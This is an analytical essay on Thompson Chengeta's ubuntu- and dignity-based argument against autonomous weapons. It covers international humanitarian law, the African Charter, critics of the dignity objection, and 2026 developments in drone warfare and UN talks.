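# Thompson Chengeta on human dignity, ubuntu and autonomous weapons

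## Autonomous weapons and Chengeta's part in the debate

The international lawyer Thompson Chengeta argues that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, the worth that every person has and that forbids treating anyone as a mere thing or means. On this view, the violation remains even if the machine aims better and makes fewer mistakes than a soldier.

Chengeta published the argument in 2016, in *Dignity, ubuntu, humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*, and based it on ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. Supporters and opponents of these weapons often ask instead whether a machine could follow the laws of war and whether it would save lives or cause more deaths. Many of them would consider the matter settled if a machine were good enough by these measures.

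### The weapons

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, uses much the same definition. It warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users will probably not know whom or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. With a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, a crew on the ground flies the aircraft, watches its video feed, picks the target and fires.

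Many weapons fall between the two. A soldier may select a tank as the target, for example, and the missile then steers itself to it. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. Chengeta uses that definition for the military robots already in service in 2016.

Chengeta's article relies on a contrast between remotely piloted drones and autonomous weapons. A drone's operator is physically absent from the scene but still in control. With an autonomous weapon the human is also "psychologically absent", because no human controls what Chengeta calls the critical functions of selecting a target, targeting it and deciding to kill. The objection is therefore to the lack of a human decision rather than to distance, since an operator who kills from another continent has still made a decision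 about the person targeted, whatever else may be wrong with the strike. Chengeta also co-wrote a 2016 article on the law on remotely piloted drones with Christof Heyns, Dapo Akande and Lawrence Hill-Cawthorne, which is listed on Liverpool John Moores University's *Dr Thompson Chengeta* page.

Chengeta's definition is also narrower than the ICRC's in one respect. He writes of machines that can decide to kill humans, whereas the ICRC's wording covers any target, including an incoming rocket. An objection based on dignity does not obviously apply to a system that shoots only at rockets, since no person is the target.

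Chengeta grants that states have reasons to want autonomous weapons. The weapons react faster than people, let a small force do the work of a larger one, and take over dirty, dull and dangerous tasks from soldiers. He accepts that they might also save civilians, because a robot does not act out of malice. He also cites accidents as a reason against them, including a 2007 training exercise in South Africa in which a robot cannon began firing without a command, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. But better engineering could in principle prevent such malfunctions, so the dignity argument has to apply even to a weapon that works as intended.

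### The law

Discussion of autonomous weapons centers on three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on how armed conflict may be fought. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, so a gunner may fire on a tank but not on the commuter bus beside it. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, so a commander may not bring down an inhabited apartment block to destroy one army truck parked outside. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians. For example, a commander should delay an attack on an arms factory until the workers leave at night, if the attack can wait.

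These rules protect civilians much more than enemy soldiers. IHL protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, but it permits killing other enemy soldiers, even when they are asleep in their barracks. A machine that reliably recognised enemy soldiers and held its fire near civilians might satisfy all three rules. Chengeta extends the protection of dignity to enemies too, so his claim has to apply even to such a machine.

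International human rights law requires states to respect individuals' rights, including the rights to life and dignity. Its standard for killing is stricter than that of IHL. A police officer may not shoot a suspect merely because the suspect belongs to a dangerous group; there must be a threat to life that the officer cannot stop by less harmful means. Human rights law still applies during armed conflict, but lawyers then usually interpret the right to life in light of IHL. Police forces could also acquire autonomous weapons, and Chengeta examined in a separate article whether a "Robocop" could comply with the rules of law enforcement.

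No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Where no specific rule applies, the Martens Clause in IHL keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the public conscience. The clause dates from the 1899 Hague Peace Conference and is named after the Russian delegate Friedrich Martens. Lawyers disagree about whether it can make a weapon unlawful on its own or only guides the interpretation of existing rules. It naturally appeals to Chengeta because it puts humanity into the text of the law, and he treats ubuntu as the equivalent of "humanity".

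Another term, meaningful human control, comes from diplomacy and campaigning. It is the standard that a human, not the weapon, must decide to use force against a person. What it requires is disputed. If an officer approves a type of target and a search area, then launches a weapon that searches for targets there for six hours, the officer has not decided on any of the people it goes on to kill. It is unclear whether approving the target type and area is enough. A competing phrase in the UN talks, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", suggests that the amount of control may vary with the situation. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a background paper on this phrase submitted by the chair of the talks. Both terms were still in use in early 2026, when, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, one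 delegation called for a prohibition on systems that do not allow for one or the other.

In the 2016 article, Chengeta sets out to assess autonomous weapons *without* meaningful human control against ubuntu, so which weapons the conclusion covers depends on how much control counts as meaningful. Chengeta also wrote about how to define meaningful human control in an article for the New York University Journal of International Law and Politics.

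### Chengeta's work and public position

Chengeta studied law in Zimbabwe, at the University of Pretoria and at Harvard Law School. He wrote his Pretoria doctorate on autonomous weapons under Christof Heyns, the UN Special Rapporteur who brought the subject before the UN Human Rights Council in a 2013 report. His later publications cover most of the legal questions these weapons raise, including who is responsible for an unlawful killing when no human chose the victim.

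An undated University of Pretoria profile describes Chengeta as a professor at Liverpool John Moores University, which appointed him in 2024. It also lists him as lead campaigner for Africa with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, legal adviser to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on disarmament. He is also principal investigator for a study of AI, robotics and human rights by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the continent's main human rights treaty. Chengeta therefore takes part in the debate as well as studying it. Human Rights Watch and other organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, aiming to ban fully autonomous weapons before any army had them.

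Chengeta stated his public position most plainly in *South Africa should lead effort to ban killer robots*, an article published in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian on 11 April 2018, days before governments met in Geneva for another round of talks. He wrote that the technology may be complicated, but the question for governments is simple: "Should machines be allowed to make life-and-death decisions?" When the question is put this way, the answer does not depend on how accurate the machines are.

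In the University of Pretoria's summary, *South Africa should lead effort to ban slaughterbots* (2018), the rest of the article argues from consequences rather than dignity. Chengeta warned that the weapons would have devastating effects and argued that no country would be safe from them. Someone could accept or reject these predictions whether or not they think it degrading for a machine to kill a person. He wanted South Africa to ban fully autonomous weapons in its own law, press for an international ban, and join Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Uganda and Zimbabwe, which he named as African countries already taking that course.

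Chengeta's argument had included a call for African leadership from the start. In 2016 he observed that only a few African states had taken part in most of the UN meetings on autonomous weapons, and he objected that the weapons, and the rules for them, would affect African countries that had not helped make either. By the time of the newspaper article, he had organised an African Union panel on the subject in Geneva.

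### What has changed since 2016

Chengeta wrote in the dignity article that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, although their development was well advanced. By June 2026, the ICRC was describing them as "already a reality".

The best-documented recent case is a Russian drone attack on a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times investigated the strike, and the Russian exile news outlet Meduza summarised the findings in *NYT* (2026). According to the Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage, the drones had cameras but no antennas that would have let an operator steer them. The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones contained small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars each. The computer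 in the drone that struck was not encrypted, so the specialists could inspect the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code that showed which kinds of target it was trained to recognise.

Ruberry (2026) reported in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these three deaths were the first Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. The evidence is detailed, but it comes from one side in the war. The Times reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article did not show the drone that killed the three Ukrainians.

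It is harder to say how much a human decided in this case. Operators are thought to have programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, where it chose its final target, perhaps propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to identify. That fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon but fits Chengeta's less neatly, because a human picked the place and, if the drone was looking for tanks, it picked an object and people died because they were near it. Nobody has shown that the drone singled out a human being, the act Chengeta argues against most directly.

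*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes Russia's V2U drones as selecting their own targets on the battlefield and lacking the parts an operator would need to control them. According to Meduza, Ukraine is testing drones in Russian-annexed Crimea that also choose their own targets, with no deaths reported so far. Such weapons remain exceptional. The machine vision that both armies use widely only locks onto a target that an operator has already chosen.

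States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty among 128 states on particular weapons. Many governments hoped to open negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons at the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026. The ICRC had proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target humans directly, and limiting the rest. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

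The conference agreed on a compromise early on 21 November, after a night of bargaining. States will "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons under IHL, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. The resulting rules could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

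Some observers now want to move the work outside the CCW, to a forum where no single state could block it. In a 2022 chapter in a book honouring Heyns, Chengeta had asked whether the CCW was the right framework for new law.

The reference to IHL in the November decision is also relevant to his argument. The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said that states must now work out which weapons IHL could ban and which they should regulate instead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Whether IHL should be the only test is disputed. Because the Martens Clause is part of IHL, arguments based on humanity can still be raised in the drafting, but it will be harder to raise arguments based on the human right to dignity.

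## How he draws on ubuntu and the African Charter

In his 2016 article, Chengeta argues from the meaning of ubuntu, a southern African word, to a conclusion about autonomous weapons. He connects the two by claiming that ubuntu means the same as "humanity", a standard that international law already contains. The article makes little use of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty. Christof Heyns made a fuller argument from the Charter a year later.

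### The word and its history

Ubuntu is a word from the Nguni languages, which include Zulu and Xhosa. Chengeta divides it into the root *-ntu*, meaning "person", and the prefix *ubu-*, which forms abstract nouns, much as "-ity" turns "human" into "humanity". Shona speakers in Zimbabwe call it *unhu* or *hunhu*.

The word did not always cover everyone. During the armed struggle against white minority rule in Zimbabwe, according to Chengeta, it stood for virtues such as goodness and kindness, which people associated with supporters of the struggle. In the 1970s it could mean a kind of humanism that black people had and white people lacked. Some Zimbabweans still use *munhu*, "person", only for a black person. By 1980, the year of independence, the meaning had widened to include every human being. In that year Stanlake J. W. T. Samkange published *Hunhuism or Ubuntuism*, which Chengeta regards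 as the first written account of ubuntu as a philosophy of government. He takes three maxims from it:

- People affirm their own humanity by recognising the humanity of others and forming respectful relations with them on that basis.
- Anyone who faces a decisive choice between wealth and another person's life should choose life.
- A king owes his status and powers to the will of the people under him.

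The first maxim is the most useful to Chengeta because it makes respect for others part of being human and contains no exception for enemies.

The article is inconsistent about ubuntu's age. In the abstract, Chengeta traces it to pre-colonial Zimbabwe, but in the body he traces ubuntu as a political philosophy to the independence struggle. Both could be true if an old everyday virtue became a political doctrine in the twentieth century, but he gives evidence only for the later date. Christian Gade, whose history of the term Chengeta cites, found the word in print as early as 1846. However, writers before 1950 used it for a human quality, and Gade found no one explaining it by the proverb "a person is a person through other persons" until sometime between 1993 and 1995. A modern doctrine can still be a good one, but the recent date weakens any claim that the relational philosophy, as writers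 now state it, is ancient.

Chengeta also describes ubuntu as a way of life in which individualism is "banished". People share food, dress properly and respect their elders, whom they address by surname because each person represents a family. A daughter-in-law's behaviour reflects on those who raised her, and no child is an orphan because children belong to the whole village.

He then follows the idea from Zimbabwe into South African law. The interim constitution for the transition from apartheid declared "a need for ubuntu but not for victimization". In 2011 the Equality Court in Johannesburg relied on ubuntu in a hate speech case against the politician Julius Malema. The court associated ubuntu with placing a high and equal value on every person, with dignity as everyone's right, and with compassion, mutual respect and civil dialogue. It also said that ubuntu favours reconciliation over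 vengeance and restorative over retributive justice. Chengeta draws his test for autonomous weapons from this list, asking whether a machine with the power to decide who dies is compatible with equal value, compassion and dignity for every person.

The constitution and the judgment both concern people who have to go on living together in one country, but Chengeta needs the same values to hold between enemies in a war. He cites a Malawian saying that a person alone is like a wild animal, while two people form a community. He concludes from this that people share enough for even an enemy to be owed better treatment than vermin. He makes this inference quickly, but later gives a reason to take it seriously. Before and during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, people called the intended victims cockroaches and snakes. Excluding an enemy from the human community made the killing easier, so a value that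 applied only within a community would not protect the people who most need it.

### From ubuntu to humanity in law

Ubuntu has no standing of its own in international law. Chengeta gives it standing by translating it as "humanity". If ubuntu is humanity, he argues, then a legal rule that relies on humanity also relies on ubuntu. He goes through several branches of law to show how many rules rely on humanity.

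According to Chengeta, the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 was the first IHL treaty to include the concept of humanity. Its signatories gave up explosive bullets lighter than 400 grammes because weapons that needlessly worsen the suffering of disabled men are contrary to "the laws of humanity". The Martens Clause followed in 1899. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice found American conduct contrary to "elementary considerations of humanity". The court had held in 1949 that these considerations also apply in peacetime.

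Chengeta's main example from human rights law is the treatment of prisoners. The UN Human Rights Committee requires states to treat everyone they detain with humanity and respect for their dignity, and it does not accept a lack of resources as an excuse. He also argues that "humanity" has two meanings in the criminal law term "crimes against humanity", because such crimes offend both humankind and its shared values.

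These examples show that the idea of humanity is used in law. They give less support to the view that humanity alone can outlaw a weapon, because in several of them the conduct already broke a more specific rule. In the Nicaragua case, the court connected the phrase to the minimum protections in Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which Chengeta also cites, invoked the Martens Clause against torture, which customary law already banned.

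The St Petersburg Declaration is the closest precedent, since states there banned a weapon for the sake of enemy soldiers. But they banned it because of the suffering the bullets caused, and a bullet causes the same suffering whether a person or a machine decides to fire it. Chengeta makes better use of this history with an argument he takes from the philosopher Peter Asaro. Many treaties codify what states already do, but states wrote the Geneva Conventions because what armies were doing offended shared moral feeling. Humanity can therefore be a reason to make a new rule even where existing practice conflicts with it. This argument supports the campaign for a treaty better than it supports a finding that autonomous weapons are already unlawful.

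Treating ubuntu as a general principle of humanity loses its focus on relationships. In the treaties, humanity is a standard for how one side treats the other, such as by caring for the wounded and feeding prisoners. Ubuntu also makes a claim about the person who gives the treatment, who becomes fully human only through relations with others. Someone who accepts that claim could argue that a society damages itself by leaving killing to machines, even if no enemy suffers more as a result. Chengeta makes a related point, that people who use such weapons fail to respect their own dignity, but he takes it from Jay Strawser's book on remote killing, where the duty is to respect one's own rationality and autonomy. He could have derived it from Samkange's first maxim of ubuntu instead.

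The translation has advantages too. It omits the rules about dress and deference to elders, which have no place in the law of war, and it lets a government with no tradition of ubuntu accept the argument. Chengeta himself says that a humanist approach is not exclusive to Africa.

### The African Charter

Chengeta reads the word "peoples" in the Charter's title as expressing the idea "I am because we are". He adds that humanity, or ubuntu, shaped many of the Charter's provisions, but does not discuss them individually. He cites Article 5, on dignity, only in a footnote listing treaty articles that mention humanity or dignity.

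The word "peoples" is weak evidence for his view. The two UN human rights covenants of 1966 already opened with a right of peoples to self-determination, and states that had recently escaped colonial rule had their own reasons to insist on such rights in 1981. A people's right also does not determine how a state may kill a member of that people.

Articles 4 and 5 bear on that question more directly. Article 4 begins by stating that "Human beings are inviolable." It entitles every human being "to respect for his life and the integrity of his person", and adds that "no one may be arbitrarily deprived of this right". Article 5 entitles every individual to respect for "the dignity inherent in a human being" and to a recognised legal status. It prohibits all forms of exploitation and degradation, particularly slavery, the slave trade, torture, and cruel, inhuman or degrading punishment and treatment.

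The word "arbitrarily" in Article 4 creates a difficulty for anyone who opposes accurate autonomous weapons. In November 2015, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights interpreted the article in its *General Comment No. 3 on the African Charter*, under which international humanitarian law (IHL) determines which killings in combat are arbitrary. If a machine kills an enemy soldier and obeys every rule of IHL, Article 4 does not seem to forbid it.

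In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Heyns offered two responses to this problem. The first is that killing without human deliberation is arbitrary in itself, even if it complies with IHL in other respects. The second relies on dignity. A soldier whom the enemy may lawfully kill has lost much of the protection of the right to life, but keeps his other rights, including the right to dignity. On Heyns's reading, the two rights are inseparable and together protect a "dignified life" rather than biological survival alone. Dignity requires that others treat each person as separate and irreplaceable, but a fully autonomous weapon, he argues, applies a general program that people wrote before they knew anything about the person it would kill.

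Heyns compares this with the mandatory death penalty. A legislature that orders death for everyone who meets certain criteria prevents the judge from considering the individual, and the Commission rejects such laws outright. The comparison is uneven, because a court judges a prisoner for what he did, whereas IHL allows human commanders to target soldiers simply for belonging to the enemy's forces, as Heyns acknowledges. An objection to killing by category would therefore apply to much ordinary warfare too. Heyns has to answer that a human who may kill by category can still decide not to in a particular case.

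The Charter is useful to Heyns because it explicitly makes dignity a right. He notes that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights mentions dignity only in passing and that the European Convention on Human Rights does not recognise it as a right. He quotes most of Article 5, although his footnote cites it as Article 7.

He takes the phrase "dignified life" from the General Comment. The Commission bases it partly on communal values widely shared in Africa, according to which the worth of each life is bound up with that of other people's lives. This is very close to ubuntu, though the Commission does not use the word there. The Commission derives practical duties from the idea, such as responding to famine and preventing deaths in childbirth.

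Much later in the document, the Commission says that states should consider new weapons technologies only if they strengthen the protection of the right to life of those affected. It adds that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force "should be subject to meaningful human control". It sets a stricter rule for police work, where officers must remain personally in control of the actual release of force. Heyns connected these requirements to the passage on communal values, but the Commission does not derive any of them from it.

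Chengeta's 2016 article does not discuss the General Comment, which the Commission had adopted seven months before he submitted the article. The argument from a dignified life is therefore Heyns's. Heyns credits Chengeta in a footnote with linking dignity to ubuntu but does not develop the link. These sources are not fully independent. Heyns supervised Chengeta, and he cited the General Comment after contributing to it, as the Commission acknowledges in its preface.

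### African governments and the African Commission

African states used similar language at the UN in April 2018. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a group of them recommended concluding a legally binding instrument "at the earliest". The African Group called giving up control to machines "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience". ADR Daily's *Killer Robots are considered weapons of mass destruction* quotes the rest of the sentence, where the group objects to machines deciding who lives or dies and "whose life is acceptable as collateral damage".

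The statement also described dignity and humanity as "the parents of all human rights". Two years earlier, Chengeta had called dignity "the mother of all rights". In the passages that the Commission and ADR Daily quote, the African Group appeals to dignity and to the Martens Clause's terms, humanity and public conscience, but does not mention ubuntu. If Chengeta's equation holds, the omission makes no difference, but a reader who doubts it cannot count these passages as evidence that governments see a conflict with ubuntu specifically.

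The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021) launched the study of AI and robotics that Chengeta leads. The resolution lists ubuntu among the African values that deserve consideration in global rules on AI, alongside a communitarian ethos and freedom from domination of one people by another. It also asks for meaningful human control to become a human rights principle covering all AI with far-reaching consequences for people. It bases this request on the threat to fundamental rights and mentions ubuntu separately. Chengeta and Manyatera (2026) later approached autonomous weapons through African freedom values in *Examining the jus ad bellum*.

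African governments may also agree less than the 2018 statement suggests. In August 2024, Olumba, Oyewole and Oche were still urging African countries to develop a common position.

### Whether the conclusion depends on ubuntu

In explaining dignity, Chengeta treats ubuntu as one source among several. He writes that letting a machine decide who lives is unacceptable if dignity comes from Judaism, Christianity or Islam, or from social values such as ubuntu, so any one of these would be enough by itself. The account of dignity he uses most comes from the Israeli jurist Aharon Barak and owes much to Immanuel Kant. In this account, a person is an end, never a mere means, and is free to write her own life story. This individualist view fits awkwardly with ubuntu, which Chengeta has praised for banishing individualism. A reader could follow his legal argument from Barak's definition to the end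 without knowing about ubuntu.

Ubuntu's first maxim might still supply a separate reason against autonomous weapons. If people affirm their humanity by recognising the humanity of others, killing an enemy without anyone considering him is a failure by the killer as well as a wrong to the person killed. But the other two maxims do not clearly favour Chengeta's conclusion. The second puts life above wealth, and a supporter of autonomous weapons could use it to demand an expensive machine that spares civilians. The third makes power depend on the people's will, which concerns who should authorise a weapon more than how it works.

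Ubuntu may also rule out too much. Judges of South Africa's Constitutional Court invoked it in 1995 when the court abolished the death penalty, even though human beings deliberate at length before an execution. If ubuntu counts against executions ordered by a judge, it would seem to count against many killings by soldiers too. Chengeta needs a further argument to show why it matters that a machine does the killing.

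Karabo Maiyane, a South African philosopher, developed a communal account of dignity and applied it to robots in healthcare and war. Maiyane argues in the doctoral thesis *Robots and dignity from an Afro-communitarian perspective* (2024) that a being has dignity if it has the capacity for communal relationships, whether by relating to others or by having others relate to it. Honouring dignity means respecting that capacity. Unlike Kant, Maiyane bases respect on the ability to live with others rather than the ability to reason alone. Maiyane therefore concludes that some uses of AI clearly undermine dignity and others clearly enhance it.

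Later that year, Maiyane's *Instruments or Agents?* argued that autonomous weapons are complex instruments, and that most objections to them, including the one from dignity, fall short once people stop treating them as agents. This seriously challenges the phrase "letting a machine decide". It is a weaker challenge to Chengeta's comparison with a mousetrap, because a mousetrap is also an instrument and he thinks setting one for human beings is degrading. However, if the weapon is only an instrument, a human must have decided to use it, and the dispute shifts to how much that person needed to know about whoever it would kill.

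Other African scholars use ubuntu to support Chengeta's policy with a different argument. In *Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Olumba, Oyewole and colleagues (2025) base collective human accountability on ubuntu and use it to argue for meaningful human control over the design, deployment and governance of the weapons. They want to protect the security and sovereignty of affected states and communities. Their argument keeps more of ubuntu's concern with relationships than the translation into "humanity" does, because it addresses what a community owes for the weapons used in its name. But it gives less protection to the individual enemy soldier, who is central to Chengeta's argument.

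Philosophers disagree about whether ubuntu can support modern law. Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued in "The end of ubuntu" (2013) that it suited small, close-knit communities of a kind South Africa no longer has, and that its revival was a project of the elite. Thaddeus Metz replied in 2014 that serious work on ubuntu had only just begun and that its moral ideas could be defended for societies today. Matolino defended the original criticism in 2015. Metz has since argued for a communal account of human dignity in a collection edited by Molefe and Allsobrook.

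Chengeta is open to the first criticism because he justifies an African perspective partly by ubuntu's influence on African communities and government policies. If he adopted Metz's defence, he would not have to prove that influence. He would, however, have to derive the objection to autonomous weapons from the principle itself, and the 2016 article mostly bases it on Barak's idea of dignity instead.

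## Why a machine's decision to kill would violate dignity

Chengeta objects to autonomous weapons because of something a machine cannot do before it kills: consider the other person and understand what killing him means. He never sets the argument out in order. Its parts appear at different points in his 2016 discussion of dignity, but they form five steps:

1. Only humans can reason about right and wrong and grasp what their acts mean. Chengeta takes this from Cicero and the Stoics, who thought that reason separates people from animals, and from Aharon Barak, who writes that only human beings form "an ethical community of rational beings".
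2. An average person thinks seriously before doing something likely to affect others, and that moment of thought pays homage to their dignity. Chengeta adds that it may not even matter if the person then goes ahead and does wrong, because he still knew that it was wrong.
3. A machine can never have this moral awareness. Chengeta cites Peter Asaro, who argues that robots cannot understand the meaning of their actions, which makes a death at their hands meaningless and arbitrary.
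4. A machine that decides to kill someone therefore treats that person as a thing, much as a mousetrap treats a mouse.
5. The killing therefore violates dignity, and with it ubuntu and humanity, even if a soldier could lawfully have killed the same person.

Chengeta wavers over the last and boldest step of his argument. In his conclusion he writes that using these weapons "will violate" the right to dignity, but in the next sentence he says force against a legitimate target "may still amount to an affront". He does give a good example of how a lawful killing can violate dignity. Some prisoners lawfully sentenced to death have waited so long that the delay itself became an outrage on their dignity, and the state had to commute the sentence to life imprisonment. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) extends the point to soldiers, who may have a right not to die arbitrarily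 or inhumanely.

### The sources of the argument

Barak calls dignity a "mother right" whose "daughter rights" include equality, reputation, family life, freedom of expression and due process. Courts can also fall back on dignity where no specific rule protects a person, which suits Chengeta's purpose because there is no treaty on autonomous weapons.

Chengeta draws an analogy with due process, asking whether a machine may assess if someone has to die, given that dignity may include a right to fair procedure. He notes that people have long rejected the use of computers to decide whether a defendant is guilty, and suggests that an algorithm that decides whether someone lives may deserve the same response. His evidence for this long-standing rejection is thin, since he cites only a 1988 book on computers and their uses. The analogy also fits police work better than war, because in war the enemy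 is allowed to shoot a soldier regardless of what he has done. Heyns's comparison with the mandatory death penalty has the same problem.

The mousetrap comparison comes from two philosophical discussions of military robots. Robert Sparrow wrote in 2011 that giving robots the power to kill seems too much like setting a mousetrap for human beings, and that it would treat enemies like vermin. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn developed the comparison in 2013, although Chengeta credits only Johnson. A mousetrap kills anything heavy enough that touches the bait. A robot's trigger is far more complicated, but Johnson and Axinn do not think this matters, because the robot still has no concern for dignity or military honour. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) quotes them as saying that letting a programmed machine "decide" to kill a human means abandoning the concept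 of human dignity.

The mousetrap comparison shows why accuracy does not answer Chengeta's objection, since a trap that caught only the right mice would still be a trap. But it mostly appeals to a feeling of revulsion, so someone who does not share that feeling will still need an explanation of what is wrong with the trap.

Heyns used a similar image in his 2013 UN report, where he described autonomous weapons as "some kind of mechanized pesticide". He called for a moratorium until states had agreed on a framework. He argued that if it is unacceptable for machines to decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can justify using them. He also suggested that such decisions may be "inherently arbitrary", which would make every resulting death an arbitrary deprivation of life. Chengeta uses these cautious claims to support a firmer conclusion.

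In *No Right To Mercy* (2020), the Polish philosopher Maciej Zając disputes the charge that a machine's decision to kill is arbitrary. He argues that a process cannot be arbitrary if it reliably reaches the decisions that experts in the laws of war would recommend, because it must then be responding to the considerations that matter under those laws. Chengeta's due-process analogy suggests a reply, although he does not use it this way. A defendant could object to a trial by computer even if the computer always reached the right verdict, because fair procedure is more than a means of getting correct results. This is plausible for trials, but to extend it to the battlefield, Chengeta would first have to show that soldiers have any procedural right of this kind.

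Chengeta also claims that people who use these weapons fail their own dignity because they do not take responsibility for their actions. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, finds this contentious, since the people who launch the weapon still make a moral decision. Guneysu (2026), in *Violence without Moral Restraints*, worries that soldiers who leave moral decisions to machines may gradually lose their moral skill, until little remains of the military virtues. Evidence could confirm or refute this prediction, whereas Chengeta's claim is meant to hold the first time anyone uses such a weapon.

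### Whether dignity is too vague

Critics complain that anyone can interpret dignity to fit his own case and that the concept gives judges too much discretion. Chengeta acknowledges that some people regard it as a "conversation stopper", but replies that judges apply liberty and equality even though those concepts are broad too. He follows Barak, who points out that judges have to give the word "dignity" in a constitution some meaning and have rules of interpretation for doing so, whereas a philosopher is free to accept or reject Kant. Chengeta adds that the core of dignity is similar around the world because the rule of law, democracy and human rights shape it everywhere.

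This is a good reply to someone who thinks dignity means nothing, because courts have used the concept to decide hard cases, including a German one about hijacked aircraft. It is a much weaker reply to a critic who accepts the concept but denies that it rules out autonomous weapons. Chengeta cites no judgment about a weapon that selects its own targets. Even if judges can decide whether such a weapon violates dignity, it does not follow that they should decide that it does.

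Chengeta also weakens his reply by praising vagueness elsewhere. He endorses the view that humanity and dignity should not have a "concrete meaning", because people could exploit a fixed definition to undermine human rights. He then uses this flexibility against T. D. Evans, who suggested that a "literally inhuman" weapon might be more humane than soldiers. Chengeta answers that "the game is over" once someone calls a weapon inhuman. But Evans meant only that the weapon is not a human being, and the dispute is about whether such a weapon must also be inhumane.

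The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher accepts dignity but thinks that opponents of autonomous weapons stretch it too far. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, calls it an "essentially open concept", which allows even fierce opponents to agree on the word. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, gives a full account of his objections. He wants to reserve the term for individuals, not the human species, and for a short list of basic rights:

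- not to suffer severe humiliation or public contempt
- to have a minimum of freedom to act and decide
- to receive help in severe need
- to have a minimum quality of life and relief from suffering
- not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends

On this account, autonomous weapons can violate civilians' dignity by making them live in intense dread. But drones and remote-controlled missiles can do the same, and Birnbacher denies that a machine's decision to kill is demeaning in itself. He thinks soldiers have even less reason to complain, because they know what war involves.

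Zając, who agrees with much of this, rejects the point about soldiers. The laws of war forbid killing them by treachery or in ways that cause needless suffering, so the way a soldier is killed can wrong him. This correction leaves room for Chengeta's argument, but Chengeta still has to show that a machine's decision to kill is a wrong of that kind. In *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), Daniel Lim argues more generally that merely asserting that autonomous weapons threaten dignity begs the question, so the claim needs independent support.

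### The soldier who deliberates

Chengeta's independent support for the claim that a machine's decision to kill would violate dignity is the idea that deliberation honours the person it concerns. But by his account, a guard who spends an evening planning to murder his prisoners, knowing that it is wrong, has acknowledged their dignity. That is hard to believe, and it fits badly with Chengeta's description of the Holocaust, which people planned at length, as an outrage against dignity.

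The best way to repair the argument is to treat deliberation as necessary but not sufficient for respecting dignity. The guard then violates dignity by what he decides, while the machine violates it because nobody has decided. Chengeta does not draw this distinction, but it is compatible with his demand that a human being assess the reasons before using force. But the repaired argument no longer shows that being killed by a machine is worse than being killed by a cruel soldier, so an army with cruel soldiers might still have a reason to replace them with machines.

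A soldier under fire may also hardly think at all, since he may have only a second to react and his training may have made the reaction automatic. Chengeta could reply that this soldier at least had the capacity to stop, which a machine lacks. He quotes Heyns making a similar point, that humans can rise above the minimum standards of the law while machines cannot. If that is the reason, the chance of mercy matters rather than the deliberation itself.

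Zając argues that an autonomous weapon will always attack once it has identified a legitimate target, while a soldier might show mercy and let an enemy go. He concludes that the absence of mercy is the only valid argument from dignity that isn't really another kind of argument, but he thinks it is far too weak to justify a global ban.

Haiden doubts even this much, at least where the targeted person pleads for his life. Engineers could program a machine to hold its fire when people throw down their weapons, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened or vengeful soldier. This is a fair point about surrender, but soldiers already have a legal duty to accept surrender. Mercy can also be shown to enemies who have not surrendered and whom nobody is obliged to spare.

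### What the machine lacks

Chengeta claims that machines can never have moral awareness, but he supports this mainly with Barak's general remarks about what distinguishes human beings. Drawing on Barak's survey of their ideas, he also attributes to Kant and several later philosophers the view that only a human may use force against a person, because only humans can reason. Kant died in 1804, long before autonomous weapons existed, and the application to machines is Chengeta's own.

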